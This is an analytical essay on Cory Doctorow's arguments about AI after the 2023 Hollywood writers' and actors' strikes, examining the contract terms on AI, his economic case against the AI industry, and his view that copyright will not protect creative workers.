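# Cory Doctorow on the 2023 Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes over AI

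## What did Hollywood's writers and actors win on AI in 2023?

Cory Doctorow is a science fiction author, journalist and activist who advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. His Lawfare author page also credits him with coining "enshittification", his word for the decay of online platforms, and with writing *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. In *How the Writers Guild sunk AI’s ship*, he wrote that Hollywood's striking writers had conceded "virtually nothing", and he presents their strike as the example for other workers whose employers want to replace them with AI.

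### The two strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA both struck in 2023. The WGA is a pair of allied unions, East and West, for film and television writers. It had 11,000 members, according to Pond (2023) in *WGA union members vote 99% to ratify 3-year contract deal with producers*. SAG-AFTRA represents American film, television, radio and video game performers. It had 160,000 members, according to its notes to them on the settlement (SAG-AFTRA, 2023).

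Both unions negotiated with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies together. This is close to sectoral bargaining, in which an industry's workers negotiate one contract with all its main employers instead of going company by company. The writers' contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets minimum pay and other terms, and a writer with a good agent can get more.

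The writers walked out on 2 May. Their leaders ended the strike 148 days later, at 12:01 a.m. on 27 September (Fortune, 2023). The actors were on strike for 118 days, from 14 July until 9 November, so both unions were on strike against the big studios for about ten weeks that summer.

Most of the writers' demands concerned pay and staffing in the streaming business. AI was included partly by luck. The screenwriter John August recalled that he first discussed the problem with guild staff in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A committee of the guild's western branch then studied it and recommended a proposal. The three-year contract expired the next spring, and by then the models had improved so much that waiting for the 2026 negotiations no longer looked safe. Three days into the strike, Coyle (2023) noted in *ChatGPT is the ‘terrifying’ subtext of the writers’ strike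 that is reshaping* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had recently used "Game of Thrones" to illustrate what AI could do.

Few of the writers' arguments depended on AI writing well. Introducing an interview with John Lopez of the guild's AI working group, Disconnect (2023) described the worry as one about power, because studios could use the tools to shift the terms of work in their favour whether or not the tools were any good. Under the MBA, studios pay and credit a writer for "literary material", meaning the writer's own written work. If the script adapts "source material", such as a novel, the writer gets a lesser credit and some payments shrink. A studio could therefore have a chatbot produce a rough draft, call the draft source material, and hire a writer to polish it at a lower rate. August told Vox that such a draft was no more source material than a Wikipedia article is, and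 that this was "the crux of what we're negotiating" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Hollywood writers strike to keep AI out of their industry*).

Copyright gave the writers little protection. Most Hollywood scripts are works made for hire, so under US law the employer or commissioning company owns the copyright from the start. Limits on what a studio could do with a script, or with an AI imitation of one, had to come mainly from the contract.

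### From annual meetings to Article 72

The WGA (2023) published a chart comparing its demands just before the strike with the companies' offers and the final deal. The guild had asked for three prohibitions on AI. The AMPTP rejected all three and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. August remembered the studios making no counter-offer and explaining that the technology was new and they did not want to limit their use of it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood studios push back on writers' dismissal of their bargaining offer* (2023), the guild's negotiators felt insulted by the offer of meetings, while the studios argued that existing contract language already protected writers.

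The companies later changed that position. On 22 August the AMPTP (2023) released details of a new offer with what it called first-of-their-kind terms on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video. The offer promised that writers would "not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The guild rejected the offer and stayed on strike for another five weeks. The final terms compare with the opening demands as follows.

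| Subject | WGA proposal, 1 May 2023 | Final contract, 25 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as writer | AI may not write or rewrite literary material | AI is not a writer, and its output is not literary material |
| Source material | AI output may not serve as source material | AI output is neither source material nor assigned material |
| Training | Companies may not use scripts under the contract to train AI | No ban; the guild reserves the right to argue that training is unlawful |
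| Use by writers | – | A writer may use AI if the company consents; the company cannot require it |
| Disclosure | – | The company must tell a writer when it hands over AI-generated material |

The guild estimated its gains from the whole contract at $233 million a year. It had asked for $429 million, and the companies had offered $86 million.

### The writers' terms

The AI terms make up a new Article 72 of the agreement, which the WGA (2023) published in full. The article covers software that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce content, and it names ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples. It distinguishes this software from the "traditional AI" used in computer graphics and visual effects, but neither counts as a writer.

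In the central clause, the companies agree that AI is not a "writer" because it is not a person, so nothing it produces counts as literary material under this contract or any earlier one. Studios may still generate as many scripts as they like, but they cannot use them to reduce a human writer's pay or credit. The WGA told members in its summary that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", which makes the clause sound more like a ban than it is.

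If a company gives a writer AI-generated text that hasn't been published or exploited and tells the writer to work from it, the company must disclose that AI produced the text. It may not treat the text as "assigned material", which would lower the writer's fee, or as source material, which would lower the writer's credit. It also may not use the text to deny the writer "separated rights", a bundle of rights in an original story that includes payments for sequels. The words "published or exploited" leave an obvious loophole, since a studio could put an AI story online first and then commission an adaptation. The companies promised not to publish AI text to evade the rule, so a dispute over this would depend on proving the studio's motive.

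Writers can use AI, but only with the company's consent and under its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright in the film. If it agrees, the finished script counts as the writer's literary material and earns the normal fee. The company cannot require a writer to use ChatGPT, or any other program that generates script text, as a condition of employment, but it can require the use of software that only checks a script for plagiarism.

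The guild failed to get a ban on training AI on writers' scripts. Both sides called the law unsettled and reserved their rights. The contract leaves the guild and some writers free to argue that such training infringes rights they have kept, but it doesn't stop a company from training on a script it owns. The companies also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their use of AI. The AMPTP had originally offered annual meetings, and the final terms doubled the frequency and added confidentiality agreements.

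### What a studio pays for an AI first draft

The contract gives the example of a studio that generates a complete screenplay with AI, hands it to Writer A and asks for a rewrite, hoping to pay only the rewrite fee. For a film with a budget of $5 million or more, the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* set the minimum fee for rewriting a screenplay at $42,653 in the contract's first period, up to 1 May 2024.

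Under Article 72 the AI screenplay does not count, so Writer A has nothing to rewrite and is the first writer on the project. The studio owes the minimum for a screenplay, $95,951, plus a supplement of $21,328 because no human writer's story came with the job:

$95,951 + $21,328 = $117,279

This is the minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment (a prose outline of the film). Writer A gets $74,626 more than the rewrite fee, or about 2.7 times as much, and the AI draft doesn't reduce A's credit. If the studio then hires Writer B to rewrite A's version, B gets the ordinary $42,653 because B is rewriting a person's work. The two fees total $159,932, the same as the studio would have paid at minimum rates without using AI.

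The same rule applies to television. If a studio supplies an AI-generated story and wants only the script for an hour of network prime time, it must pay $43,862 for story and script together instead of $28,858 for the script alone.

These terms protect the fee of a writer the studio has decided to hire, but they do not require the studio to hire one. For television series, the contract partly addresses this by setting minimum staff sizes. The guild had asked for at least six writers on a series, rising to twelve on long seasons, and the companies had refused to make a counter-offer. The final contract requires three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve episodes, and six for thirteen or more. Most of the required writers are also guaranteed 20 weeks' work, or work for the life of the writers' room if that is shorter. These rules do not mention AI, but a chatbot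 cannot fill one of the places because it is not a writer under the MBA. A show is exempt if one writer writes every episode, and films have no equivalent rule.

### The actors' terms

The threat to actors was more personal because a studio could copy the performer as well as the work. SAG-AFTRA's *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update* listed protection from AI alongside pay among the issues affecting the profession's survival. Most of what the union won on AI concerns digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness.

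Under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement*, a producer who wants to scan an actor for a replica must normally give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's signed consent. The producer also needs consent to create new footage with the replica, and must give a "reasonably specific" description of the use. If the replica plays scenes the actor would otherwise have played in person, the producer pays the actor's daily rate for the days those scenes would have taken. For example, if a producer hires an actor for one day and estimates that the replica saved four more days of shooting, it owes the actor for those four days too, plus any residuals (payments for later showings) that would have been due. To use the replica in a different film, the producer must get consent again and negotiate a separate price, with the day rate as the minimum.

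The exceptions are wide. A producer needs no consent if the footage stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", or for many routine changes after shooting, including altering lip movements to fit a foreign language. The producer owes nothing extra if the actor's existing fee would have covered the additional days, and it estimates the days saved itself, in "good faith". Background actors got one firmer protection, which bars producers from using their replicas to avoid hiring the number of extras that the contract covers for a scene. If a producer violates an actor's rights, the actor can go to arbitration but can win only money, so an arbitrator could not order the replica removed from the film.

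The rules on synthetic performers are much weaker. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but is not recognisable as anyone in particular. A producer therefore has nobody to ask for consent, unless the producer typed a real actor's name into the AI system to copy a recognisable feature such as the eyes. Otherwise, a producer who casts a synthetic performer in place of a human must notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The union has no veto, and "if any" means the payment can be zero. On AI training, the producers agreed only to meet regularly and discuss pay, again "if any".

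### The members' complaints

This part of the deal split the union. Jacobin's *In SAG-AFTRA Ratification Vote, AI Is the Biggest Source of Contention* (2023) reported that some members had wanted a ban. Hyperallergic's *AI Protections Prove Polarizing Among SAG Members* quoted Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised SAG-AFTRA on AI, comparing the terms to the union approving the use of non-union actors. She and the actor Matthew Modine gave AI as a reason to vote no, according to Fortune (2023).

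Shaan Sharma, one of the union's negotiators, agreed with much of this. "We knowingly accepted an AI section that we know has loopholes," he told the public radio station WEMU (2023). He argued that an actor without clout might sign away the use of a replica "for a buck". The contract prevents this when a producer reuses a scan in another film, because the producer must pay at least the day rate. But if a producer builds a replica from existing material without employing the actor on the film, the contract requires consent and bargaining and sets no minimum price.

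Another objection, quoted in Screen Daily, was that producers could make consent to AI a condition of getting the job. The actors' contract does little to prevent this. It lets a producer get consent for use in the film at hand through a separately signed clause in the employment contract, when most actors are least able to refuse. The writers' contract bars companies from making the use of AI a condition of employment, but the actors' consent clauses have no matching rule.

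Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, acknowledged that the terms were imperfect. "I can guarantee you we couldn't have stopped AI no matter how long" the strike lasted, he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). His claim can't be tested, but the union did seek more protection against synthetic performers in its 2026 contract. That contract requires producers to show "significant additional value" before using one, RedShark News (2026) reported.

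The actors approved their 2023 deal on 5 December by 78.33% to 21.67%. Turnout was 38.15%, so about three in ten eligible members voted yes. The writers had ratified theirs in October by 8,435 votes to 90, according to the WGA's *2023 MBA Ratified* (2023).

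## Why did Doctorow see the writers' contract as a blow to the AI industry?

Doctorow published *How the Writers Guild sunk AI's ship* on 1 October 2023, four days after the strike ended. The essay is mostly about money. He argues that AI companies can survive only if employers buy their products in order to cut staff, and that the writers had shown how staff can stop this. His reasoning has six steps:

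1. AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars on engineers, chips, data centres and electricity, and they lose money doing it.
2. Investors keep paying because they expect trillions in return.
3. Individuals paying a few dollars a month can't provide that return. The money has to come from enterprise licences, which are company-wide subscriptions.
4. Companies buy these licences so that they can fire workers and pass the savings to shareholders.
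5. The writers' contract stops studios from paying writers less when they use AI.
6. Studios therefore have no reason to spend millions on licences, and other workers can win the same protection.

Doctorow's argument depends heavily on other workers following the writers' example, because the guild is small and a company the size of OpenAI would hardly notice if the studios stopped buying AI to replace writers. He wrote that the writers had "established the playbook" for everyone else whose job AI's promoters were offering to eliminate. In May, the Los Angeles Times' *The writers strike is only the beginning* (2023) had already described the strike as part of a wider rebellion and named Big Tech and "your boss" as the people AI would serve.

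There is a gap between the fifth step and the sixth. Doctorow accurately writes that the contract allows AI and protects pay, but he then treats it as if it also stopped studios from using AI to fire writers, which it doesn't. At minimum rates, a studio saves nothing by giving a writer a chatbot's first draft. It can still save money by commissioning fewer scripts or by expecting each writer to write more of them with AI's help, and only television series have minimum staff sizes. A studio might also want an enterprise AI licence for its marketing department, which the guild doesn't represent.

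### Criti-hype

Doctorow thought the strike had helped AI companies before it hurt them. For 148 days the news reported that AI threatened writers' jobs, and he called this "a gift from the heavens" for the industry. Professional writers' fear of AI could persuade investors that it was powerful and employers that it was worth buying.

This is "criti-hype", a word the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that repeats a seller's exaggerated claims and so helps to sell the product. Doctorow's older example is online advertising. Critics warned that Facebook could control people's minds, which in his view helped it charge advertisers more, since even its enemies agreed that the adverts worked.

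He makes the same charge against AI safety, the field concerned with preventing advanced AI from causing catastrophes. He called warnings that AI might wipe out humanity "pure criti-hype" because they present the product as immensely powerful. He contrasts them with "AI ethics", by which he means criticism of AI's failures, such as bias and confident falsehoods, and of the harm to workers who label its data. He still held this view in July 2026, when he told the magazine Red Pepper that people who worry about AI becoming God, or taking every job, help technology companies raise capital.

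Safety researchers usually reply that many of the people giving these warnings have nothing to sell. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paperclip scenario that Doctorow mocks, in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys everything else. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind chatbots, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about its dangers. In an open letter that March, the Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, a request unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

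The charge fits company executives better. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and OpenAI and Anthropic depended on money from outside investors. Doctorow's argument explains why a company might like such warnings to spread, but the warnings could still be true.

### Scripts that are merely watchable

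Doctorow did not think chatbots could do a screenwriter's job, or that the studios believed they could. He compared the studios to companies that replaced telephone operators with automated menus, which were worse at solving callers' problems but good enough that callers put up with them. He thought the studios were betting that once AI could produce a script that "wasn't completely unwatchable", financial markets would push every studio to switch and audiences would accept the result.

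The essay doesn't explain why audiences would be so patient, but Doctorow had given a reason that August in *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain*, a post in his newsletter, Pluralistic. With only four major studios, he argued, viewers are like travellers at an airport snack bar, who pay $18 for a cheese sandwich because they can't go anywhere else. He also thought executives would enjoy the change, because they already give writers instructions that sound like chatbot prompts (his example is *E.T.* with a dog as the hero) and could give them to a chatbot without anyone rolling their eyes.

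This is a plausible motive, but Doctorow cites no studio document or executive to show that anyone was making the bet. The snack bar comparison is also weak, because a bored viewer can switch to YouTube or stop watching. His account does explain why writers had reason to fear even a bad screenwriting machine, so his case for the strike never depended on AI writing well.

### Which claims depend on AI being bad?

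Several of his other claims do depend on AI staying bad at skilled work. If AI is a "florid liar" that helps writers only in minor ways, businesses have little reason to buy it except to fire people, and individuals will pay for it only as amusement.

That summer, however, a free program did work for Doctorow that people pay lawyers to do. *How plausible sentence generators are changing the bullshit wars* (2023) describes how he asked a website to help him write a legal threat to American Airlines, which owed him more than $400. Without his realising it, the site used a chatbot to rewrite his draft, and he thought the result read as if a $600-an-hour paralegal had written it. He explained that legal threats are a form of bad writing to begin with, and in the same piece he dismissed AI-written short stories as terrible.

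Three years later, the claim that AI can't do the jobs its sellers promise has become much harder to defend, at least in programming. GitHub, which sells AI coding tools, used AI to rebuild the software behind one of its products in about three and a half months. The AI cost about $120,000, and the engineer who did most of the work estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). An employer can want those savings without firing anyone. Screenwriting may be different, since a script can't be tested by running it as a program can, but the enterprise-licence argument was about workers in general.

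Doctorow still stresses the technology's limits. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he said that language models sometimes move a chess piece onto an occupied square because they have no model of the board. But he now puts more emphasis on a different explanation for the boom. He argues that experts have power because employers need their knowledge, and that investors love a technology that promises to let them replace expertise with money. This argument doesn't depend on AI failing, since experts would lose even more power if the substitution worked.

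Doctorow's claim that has held up best is that workers can refuse to be replaced, however capable AI becomes. He writes that even someone who believes the industry's boasts should see from the strike that workers "won't let it" replace them. This claim rests on his view that people choose how to use a technology, and that the important questions are who it serves and who it is used against. The contract supports him because it treats a chatbot's screenplay the same way however good it is.

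But the writers' power to win such a clause again probably depends on how good AI is, even though the contract's wording does not. Their strike hurt because the studios had no other good source of scripts. The guild has to renegotiate every three years, and if AI could supply scripts that audiences liked, a studio could wait much longer before settling.

### Techdirt's objection

A critic had made a similar point in May 2023, in Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not*. He supported the writers on pay but thought they were badly wrong about AI. He wrote that ChatGPT could do in three minutes the outlining and character work that had taken him weeks or months, and he compared forbidding it to banning aeroplanes because people enjoy driving. In his view, a writer should lose the job if AI could do it better, and a union could only delay this. His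 example was the British print unions' strike of 1986, which lasted a year and failed to keep computers out of newspapers.

The final contract addresses part of this. The guild gave up its demand for a complete ban, and writers can use AI if the company agrees. One reader's reply to the article also identified the writers' worry, predicting that studios would hire people for two weeks to write prompts and then let them go. The 2023 contract responds directly to that kind of hiring by guaranteeing weeks of work, but only in television.

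The comparison with the printers is more useful than the one with aeroplanes. Rupert Murdoch's News International sacked its striking printers and produced its papers at a new plant in Wapping with other workers. The strike failed because the company could operate without the strikers, which the studios couldn't do in 2023. In the comments, the Techdirt author described how that might change. He imagined outsiders generating a hundred films in an afternoon at no cost, with two becoming runaway successes. His numbers were guesses, but the scenario is a problem for Doctorow's argument because a union contract binds only the companies that sign it. If studios with no writers could attract large audiences, the guild's employers would lose business to them even while complying fully with Article 72.

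### Did the writers concede "virtually nothing"?

The writers conceded their demand for a ban on training AI with their scripts, which was one of their three original AI proposals and not a minor one. In May, guild negotiator August (2023) wrote in *My history with AI* that one purpose of the proposal was to keep writers' work out of the algorithms. WBUR (2023) still listed the ban among the guild's aims in mid-August. The final contract only preserves each side's right to argue about the law. The guild also settled for a package worth a little over half of what it had asked for.

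Doctorow doesn't mention the training ban in the essay. He had also left it out two weeks earlier in *How To Think About Scraping*, where he urged other creators to follow the strikers' example. He wrote that the strikers wanted a contract to stop studios from replacing them, not a copyright law to control training. That was true, but the writers also wanted the contract to control training, and the guild cared enough about this to put it in its opening demands. Doctorow thinks that training a model is legitimate and that the real fight is over jobs, so he may not have thought losing that demand mattered much.

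He also overstated a gain he ranked above the AI terms. He wrote that the studios would finally disclose how many people watched their streaming shows, which would help writers bargain. The studios agreed to give the guild the hours viewed for their own big-budget streaming series and films, under a confidentiality agreement. The guild can share only combined figures with its members, so a writer with a hit show still doesn't get its numbers to use in a negotiation.

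Doctorow made a stronger claim in November 2024, writing in *Harpercollins wants authors to sign away AI training rights* that screenwriters had "comprehensively won the right to control AI in the writers' room". But the writers share that control with the company, which can refuse them permission to use AI. "Virtually nothing" is fair for the rules on pay and credit, where the writers got most of what they needed, but wrong for the deal as a whole.

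### Did AI's ship sink?

The forecast in the essay's title has not come true so far. In December 2026, Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). These totals combine revenue from businesses and individual subscribers, so they can't show exactly how well enterprise licences are selling, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the writers sank the market.

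Doctorow was right about the losses. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, and its annual rate of revenue had barely changed in two months. The company still needs investors, as he said it would. He told Red Pepper in July that the industry had committed more than $1.4 trillion to infrastructure while revenue had "yet to materialise". That is literally false, but a year of OpenAI's revenue at November's rate would be less than 4% of that sum. The industry could still run out of money, but that alone wouldn't prove the essay right. Doctorow predicted that organised workers would destroy the demand for AI, and high costs could ruin the companies whatever workers did.

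Visual effects artists at Disney's Marvel studio had just voted to unionise, and Doctorow expected them to protect themselves as the writers had. He wrote that if Disney delayed, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, would force it to honour the terms other unionised workers had.

The vote was an advance in a trade with almost no unions, but it covered only about 50 people, and outside firms do most of the effects work on big films. His hope for the NLRB was mistaken from the start, because the Supreme Court ruled in *H.K. Porter v. NLRB* in 1970 that the board can order a company to bargain but can't make it accept a particular term. The politics later changed too, and President Trump dismissed the board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, in January 2025. Doctorow had reason to know how much such a change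 could matter, because two weeks before the essay, in *Biden should support the UAW*, he had repeated the journalist Hamilton Nolan's observation that workers who strike without government support have historically lost.

### What did he write about the actors?

Doctorow doesn't discuss the actors in the essay, though they were still on strike when he published it. Earlier that September he had praised the actors and writers picketing in the heat near his home in Los Angeles, and had held up both unions as an example in his post on scraping. Only one post in the newsletter has the tag "wga strike". That post is mainly about web scraping and also has a tag for the actors' strike.

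Doctorow returned to the actors briefly in his 2024 post about HarperCollins, where he wrote that the studios had "locked out" their actors for 118 days over AI, but it was a strike that the actors' union had called. His economic argument would have fitted part of their dispute. The Markup's *The Writers Strike Over AI Is Bigger Than Hollywood* (2023) reported the union negotiators' claim that the studios had proposed scanning background actors and using the scans forever, though the studios denied it. The actors' contract removes much of the saving from a digital replica by making studios pay for the days of work it replaces. It does much less about synthetic performers, which may cost a producer nothing beyond the software, so they still give studios the reason to buy AI that Doctorow thought the writers had taken away.

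Doctorow paid more attention to performers outside the film contract. In the tagged post, he wrote that video game voice actors had to begin recording sessions by signing over the right to train an AI on their voices. He took this as proof that a right is of little use to someone who has to give it up to get the job.

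## Why does Doctorow think copyright will not protect creative workers?

In Pluralistic's *AI "art" and uncanniness* (May 2024), Doctorow argued that copyright would not protect artists and authors from AI as the strike had protected screenwriters. Many of them hoped it would, because if AI companies needed permission to train on a book or a picture, the person who made it could refuse or charge a fee. Doctorow argues that training doesn't infringe copyright, and that a law to change that would do damage elsewhere. He also argues that creative workers would have to sign any new right over to their employers. He calls this economic argument "the most important point", and it could hold even if he is wrong about the law.

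### Is training a kind of copying?

Doctorow divides AI training into three stages and considers each one lawful. A company first makes temporary copies of many works, as a search engine does. It then analyses them mathematically, as researchers did when they measured the shrinking vocabulary of Agatha Christie's late novels and saw signs of dementia. Finally, it publishes its measurements as a piece of software, called a model.

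Doctorow regards the temporary copying as "unequivocally fair use". Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. To decide whether copying qualifies, judges weigh its purpose, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

He accepts that a model infringes if it memorises a work and can reproduce it, but he treats this as an error that developers could remove by checking the model against its training data. Otherwise, he argues, a model keeps too little of each work for the law to care about. He says the image generator Midjourney retains about one byte of each picture. For a picture of 300 kilobytes, the share is:

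1 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.0000033 = 0.00033%

Doctorow prints 0.0000033%, which is a hundred times too small, apparently because he put a percentage sign after the fraction. The correct figure is still tiny, but it is an average, and a model that retains almost nothing of most pictures can still retain nearly all of a few. Doctorow's own example is the Getty Images watermark, which appears on so many photographs that a model may learn to reproduce it whole.

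Language models also have far more room for each work than image models do. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 60 terabytes of text. The model takes up about 0.8 terabytes, or more than 1% of the size of that text. Much of this space must go to general patterns such as grammar, so Llama doesn't store 1% of every book, but the one-byte argument is still much weaker for scripts than for pictures.

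### Where the courts stand

Two federal judges in California gave AI companies partial victories in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had shown too little harm. He suggested that other authors might win with evidence that AI-generated books were flooding their market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* pointed out that each decision depended on the evidence in its case.

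The first appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the AI company. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. ROSS's contractors used thousands of Westlaw's "headnotes", which are short summaries of points of law, to write about 25,000 training memos. The search engine showed users only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. The court still held that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete with it directly.

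The ruling is hard to reconcile with Doctorow's three stages, since ROSS also copied text to analyse it and sold a product that didn't display it. He could answer that the memos were more than temporary copies. The court also stressed that ROSS's system was not generative AI, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected its reasoning to be tested in the generative AI cases almost immediately. Not all authors welcome the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use.

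Judge Sidney Stein in New York is due to decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use, a ruling with wider consequences. His cases include suits by The New York Times and by the Authors Guild, a book authors' organisation separate from the WGA. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the US government is among those backing fair use.

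Much of the dispute is about whether AI companies could realistically pay. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court that a robust market in training licences already exists. Sag (2026), a law professor, argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counted eight more AI lawsuits filed by copyright owners that month. Doctorow may turn out to be right about generative AI, but judges disagree on a question he presents as obvious.

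### What else would a new law forbid?

Congress could require permission for training regardless of how the courts rule. Doctorow worries that such a law would also restrict search engines, archives and researchers. A politician might use it to stop people from copying a campaign website and then deny having made the promises on it. He also cites the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which used language models to help the Innocence Project New Orleans extract information from wrongful conviction case files.

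Careful drafting could prevent much of this. EU law already lets research organisations analyse works they have lawful access to, while copyright owners can opt out of analysis by companies. In Pluralistic's *Supreme Court saves artists from AI*, published in March 2026, Doctorow allowed that a reader might think a law could ban training but spare the useful activities, but he wrote, "Even if that's so, it still wouldn't help artists."

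### Lunch money

In *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), Doctorow and the law professor Rebecca Giblin argue that giving creative workers more copyright is like giving a bullied child more lunch money, because the bullies will take that too. The bullies are the handful of publishers, studios, record labels and online stores that stand between artists and their audiences. A writer who refuses one publisher's terms has few others to try, and they want much the same terms.

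Doctorow's broadest evidence is that over the past 40 years, copyright has come to last longer, cover more and carry heavier penalties, and entertainment companies have grown richer, while artists' share of the income has fallen. This shows that stronger copyright did not prevent the fall, but it doesn't show how artists would have done without it.

A more direct example is the video game voice actors, who Doctorow says had to agree to AI training at the start of each session or lose the work. The studios were acting as if actors already had a legal right to control AI training, and were making them sign it away in advance. He expects every creative worker's contract to contain a similar clause if the right becomes law.

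If Congress added a right over AI training to copyright, screenwriters wouldn't even get the chance to sign it away, because the studio would normally own it from the first draft. Two weeks into the strike, August (2023) told the US Copyright Office in *AI and Copyright* that guild writers "are not copyright owners", because they create works for hire. The studio could sell the scripts to an AI company and then use the resulting model to hire fewer writers, which Doctorow calls a chance to "double dip".

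### The sampling precedent

Doctorow thinks something similar has already happened in music. Early hip-hop artists sampled old records without permission. Many of the musicians they sampled were Black artists whose labels had given them terrible deals, and they were angry to see others make money from their work. Court cases and commercial pressure then led to a licensing system, but he says little of the money reached those musicians. Today, an artist who wants to use samples generally has to sign with one of the three big labels, accept its standard contract and give up about $500 of the advance for each licence, typically to a label.

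The system also changed the music. Doctorow writes that clearing every sample on Public Enemy's *It Takes a Nation of Millions to Hold Us Back* would push the break-even price of a CD to $150. Most of De La Soul's albums were unavailable for 15 years, and the group's Trugoy the Dove died a few weeks before they returned. (That was in 2023, a year later than Doctorow dates it.)

Only part of this argument applies to AI. Sampling licences hurt musicians twice, because musicians were the buyers as well as the supposed beneficiaries. AI companies would buy the training licences, and an illustrator has no reason to mind if Midjourney's costs go up. The point about who receives the money still applies, at least to people whose employer or label owns their work.

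Doctorow concluded that media companies want payment for AI models and have no wish to prevent them. He inferred this from a press release in which the record labels' trade association responded to Disney and Universal's lawsuit against Midjourney by praising "partnerships" between AI companies and the entertainment business. An example soon followed in October 2025, when Universal Music settled its copyright suit against Udio, an AI music company, and the two announced plans for a licensed service.

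### Authors who keep their copyrights

This argument fits novelists less well because they usually keep their copyrights and license particular uses to a publisher. The Authors Guild says standard book contracts do not give publishers the right to license AI training, so AI companies should need the author's consent and the author should get most of the money.

In November 2024, HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book in an AI licensing deal, with the same amount going to the publisher. The Authors Guild welcomed the fact that authors had a choice but thought half was far too large a share for the publisher. The offer counts against the lunch-money comparison, since HarperCollins asked authors first and offered to pay them. But it covered existing books, whose contracts HarperCollins couldn't change without the authors' agreement. Doctorow's prediction is mainly about new contracts,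 and a new author will have less power to refuse a training clause.

In the Anthropic settlement, authors got money because they had copyrights, which is a bigger challenge to Doctorow's view. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to end the *Bartz* case, and that the settlement won approval in July 2026. It covers nearly half a million books at about $3,000 each, before legal fees and the publisher's share.

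The authors were paid because of piracy, though. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so under his decision a company that buys one copy of each book owes the authors nothing more. Doctorow had foreseen a result like this in Pluralistic in August 2023. He guessed that the authors' lawyers were betting that AI companies had gathered their data in "incredibly sleazy" ways and would pay heavily to keep the details out of court. He was happy for artists to take the money, but he complained that the lawyers were misleading them about what copyright covers.

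The WGA has also turned to copyright. In December 2024 it urged the major studios to sue companies that had trained AI on its members' work, and argued that the studios hold some of the rights in trust for writers. This request is awkward for Doctorow, because the union he tells others to imitate wants the studios to enforce a claim he rejects. It also supports his argument, since the guild had to ask its members' employers to sue. A year later, Disney announced a deal to license its characters to OpenAI, and the guild complained that Disney seemed to be approving the theft of writers' work.

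Noble and McSherry (2026), in *EFF to Courts*, also wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that using copyright to entrench gatekeepers helps neither the public nor individual artists. But some creators care more about consent than income. A self-published novelist or an independent illustrator may not want their work in the training data, and has no employer to take away the right to refuse. Doctorow could reply that they still depend on Amazon or another platform, which could demand that right in its terms of service. That is plausible, but he doesn't show that it would happen to all of them.

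### A licence nobody can sign away

Doctorow does favour some parts of copyright. If Congress wants to change how training works, he suggests collective licensing, in which one body licenses many creators' works and divides the fees. He likes it because a well-designed scheme pays creators money that they "can't" bargain away. US internet radio works roughly like this. By law, half of the royalties under the standard licence go to the recording's owner, usually a label, and half go to the performers without passing through the label.

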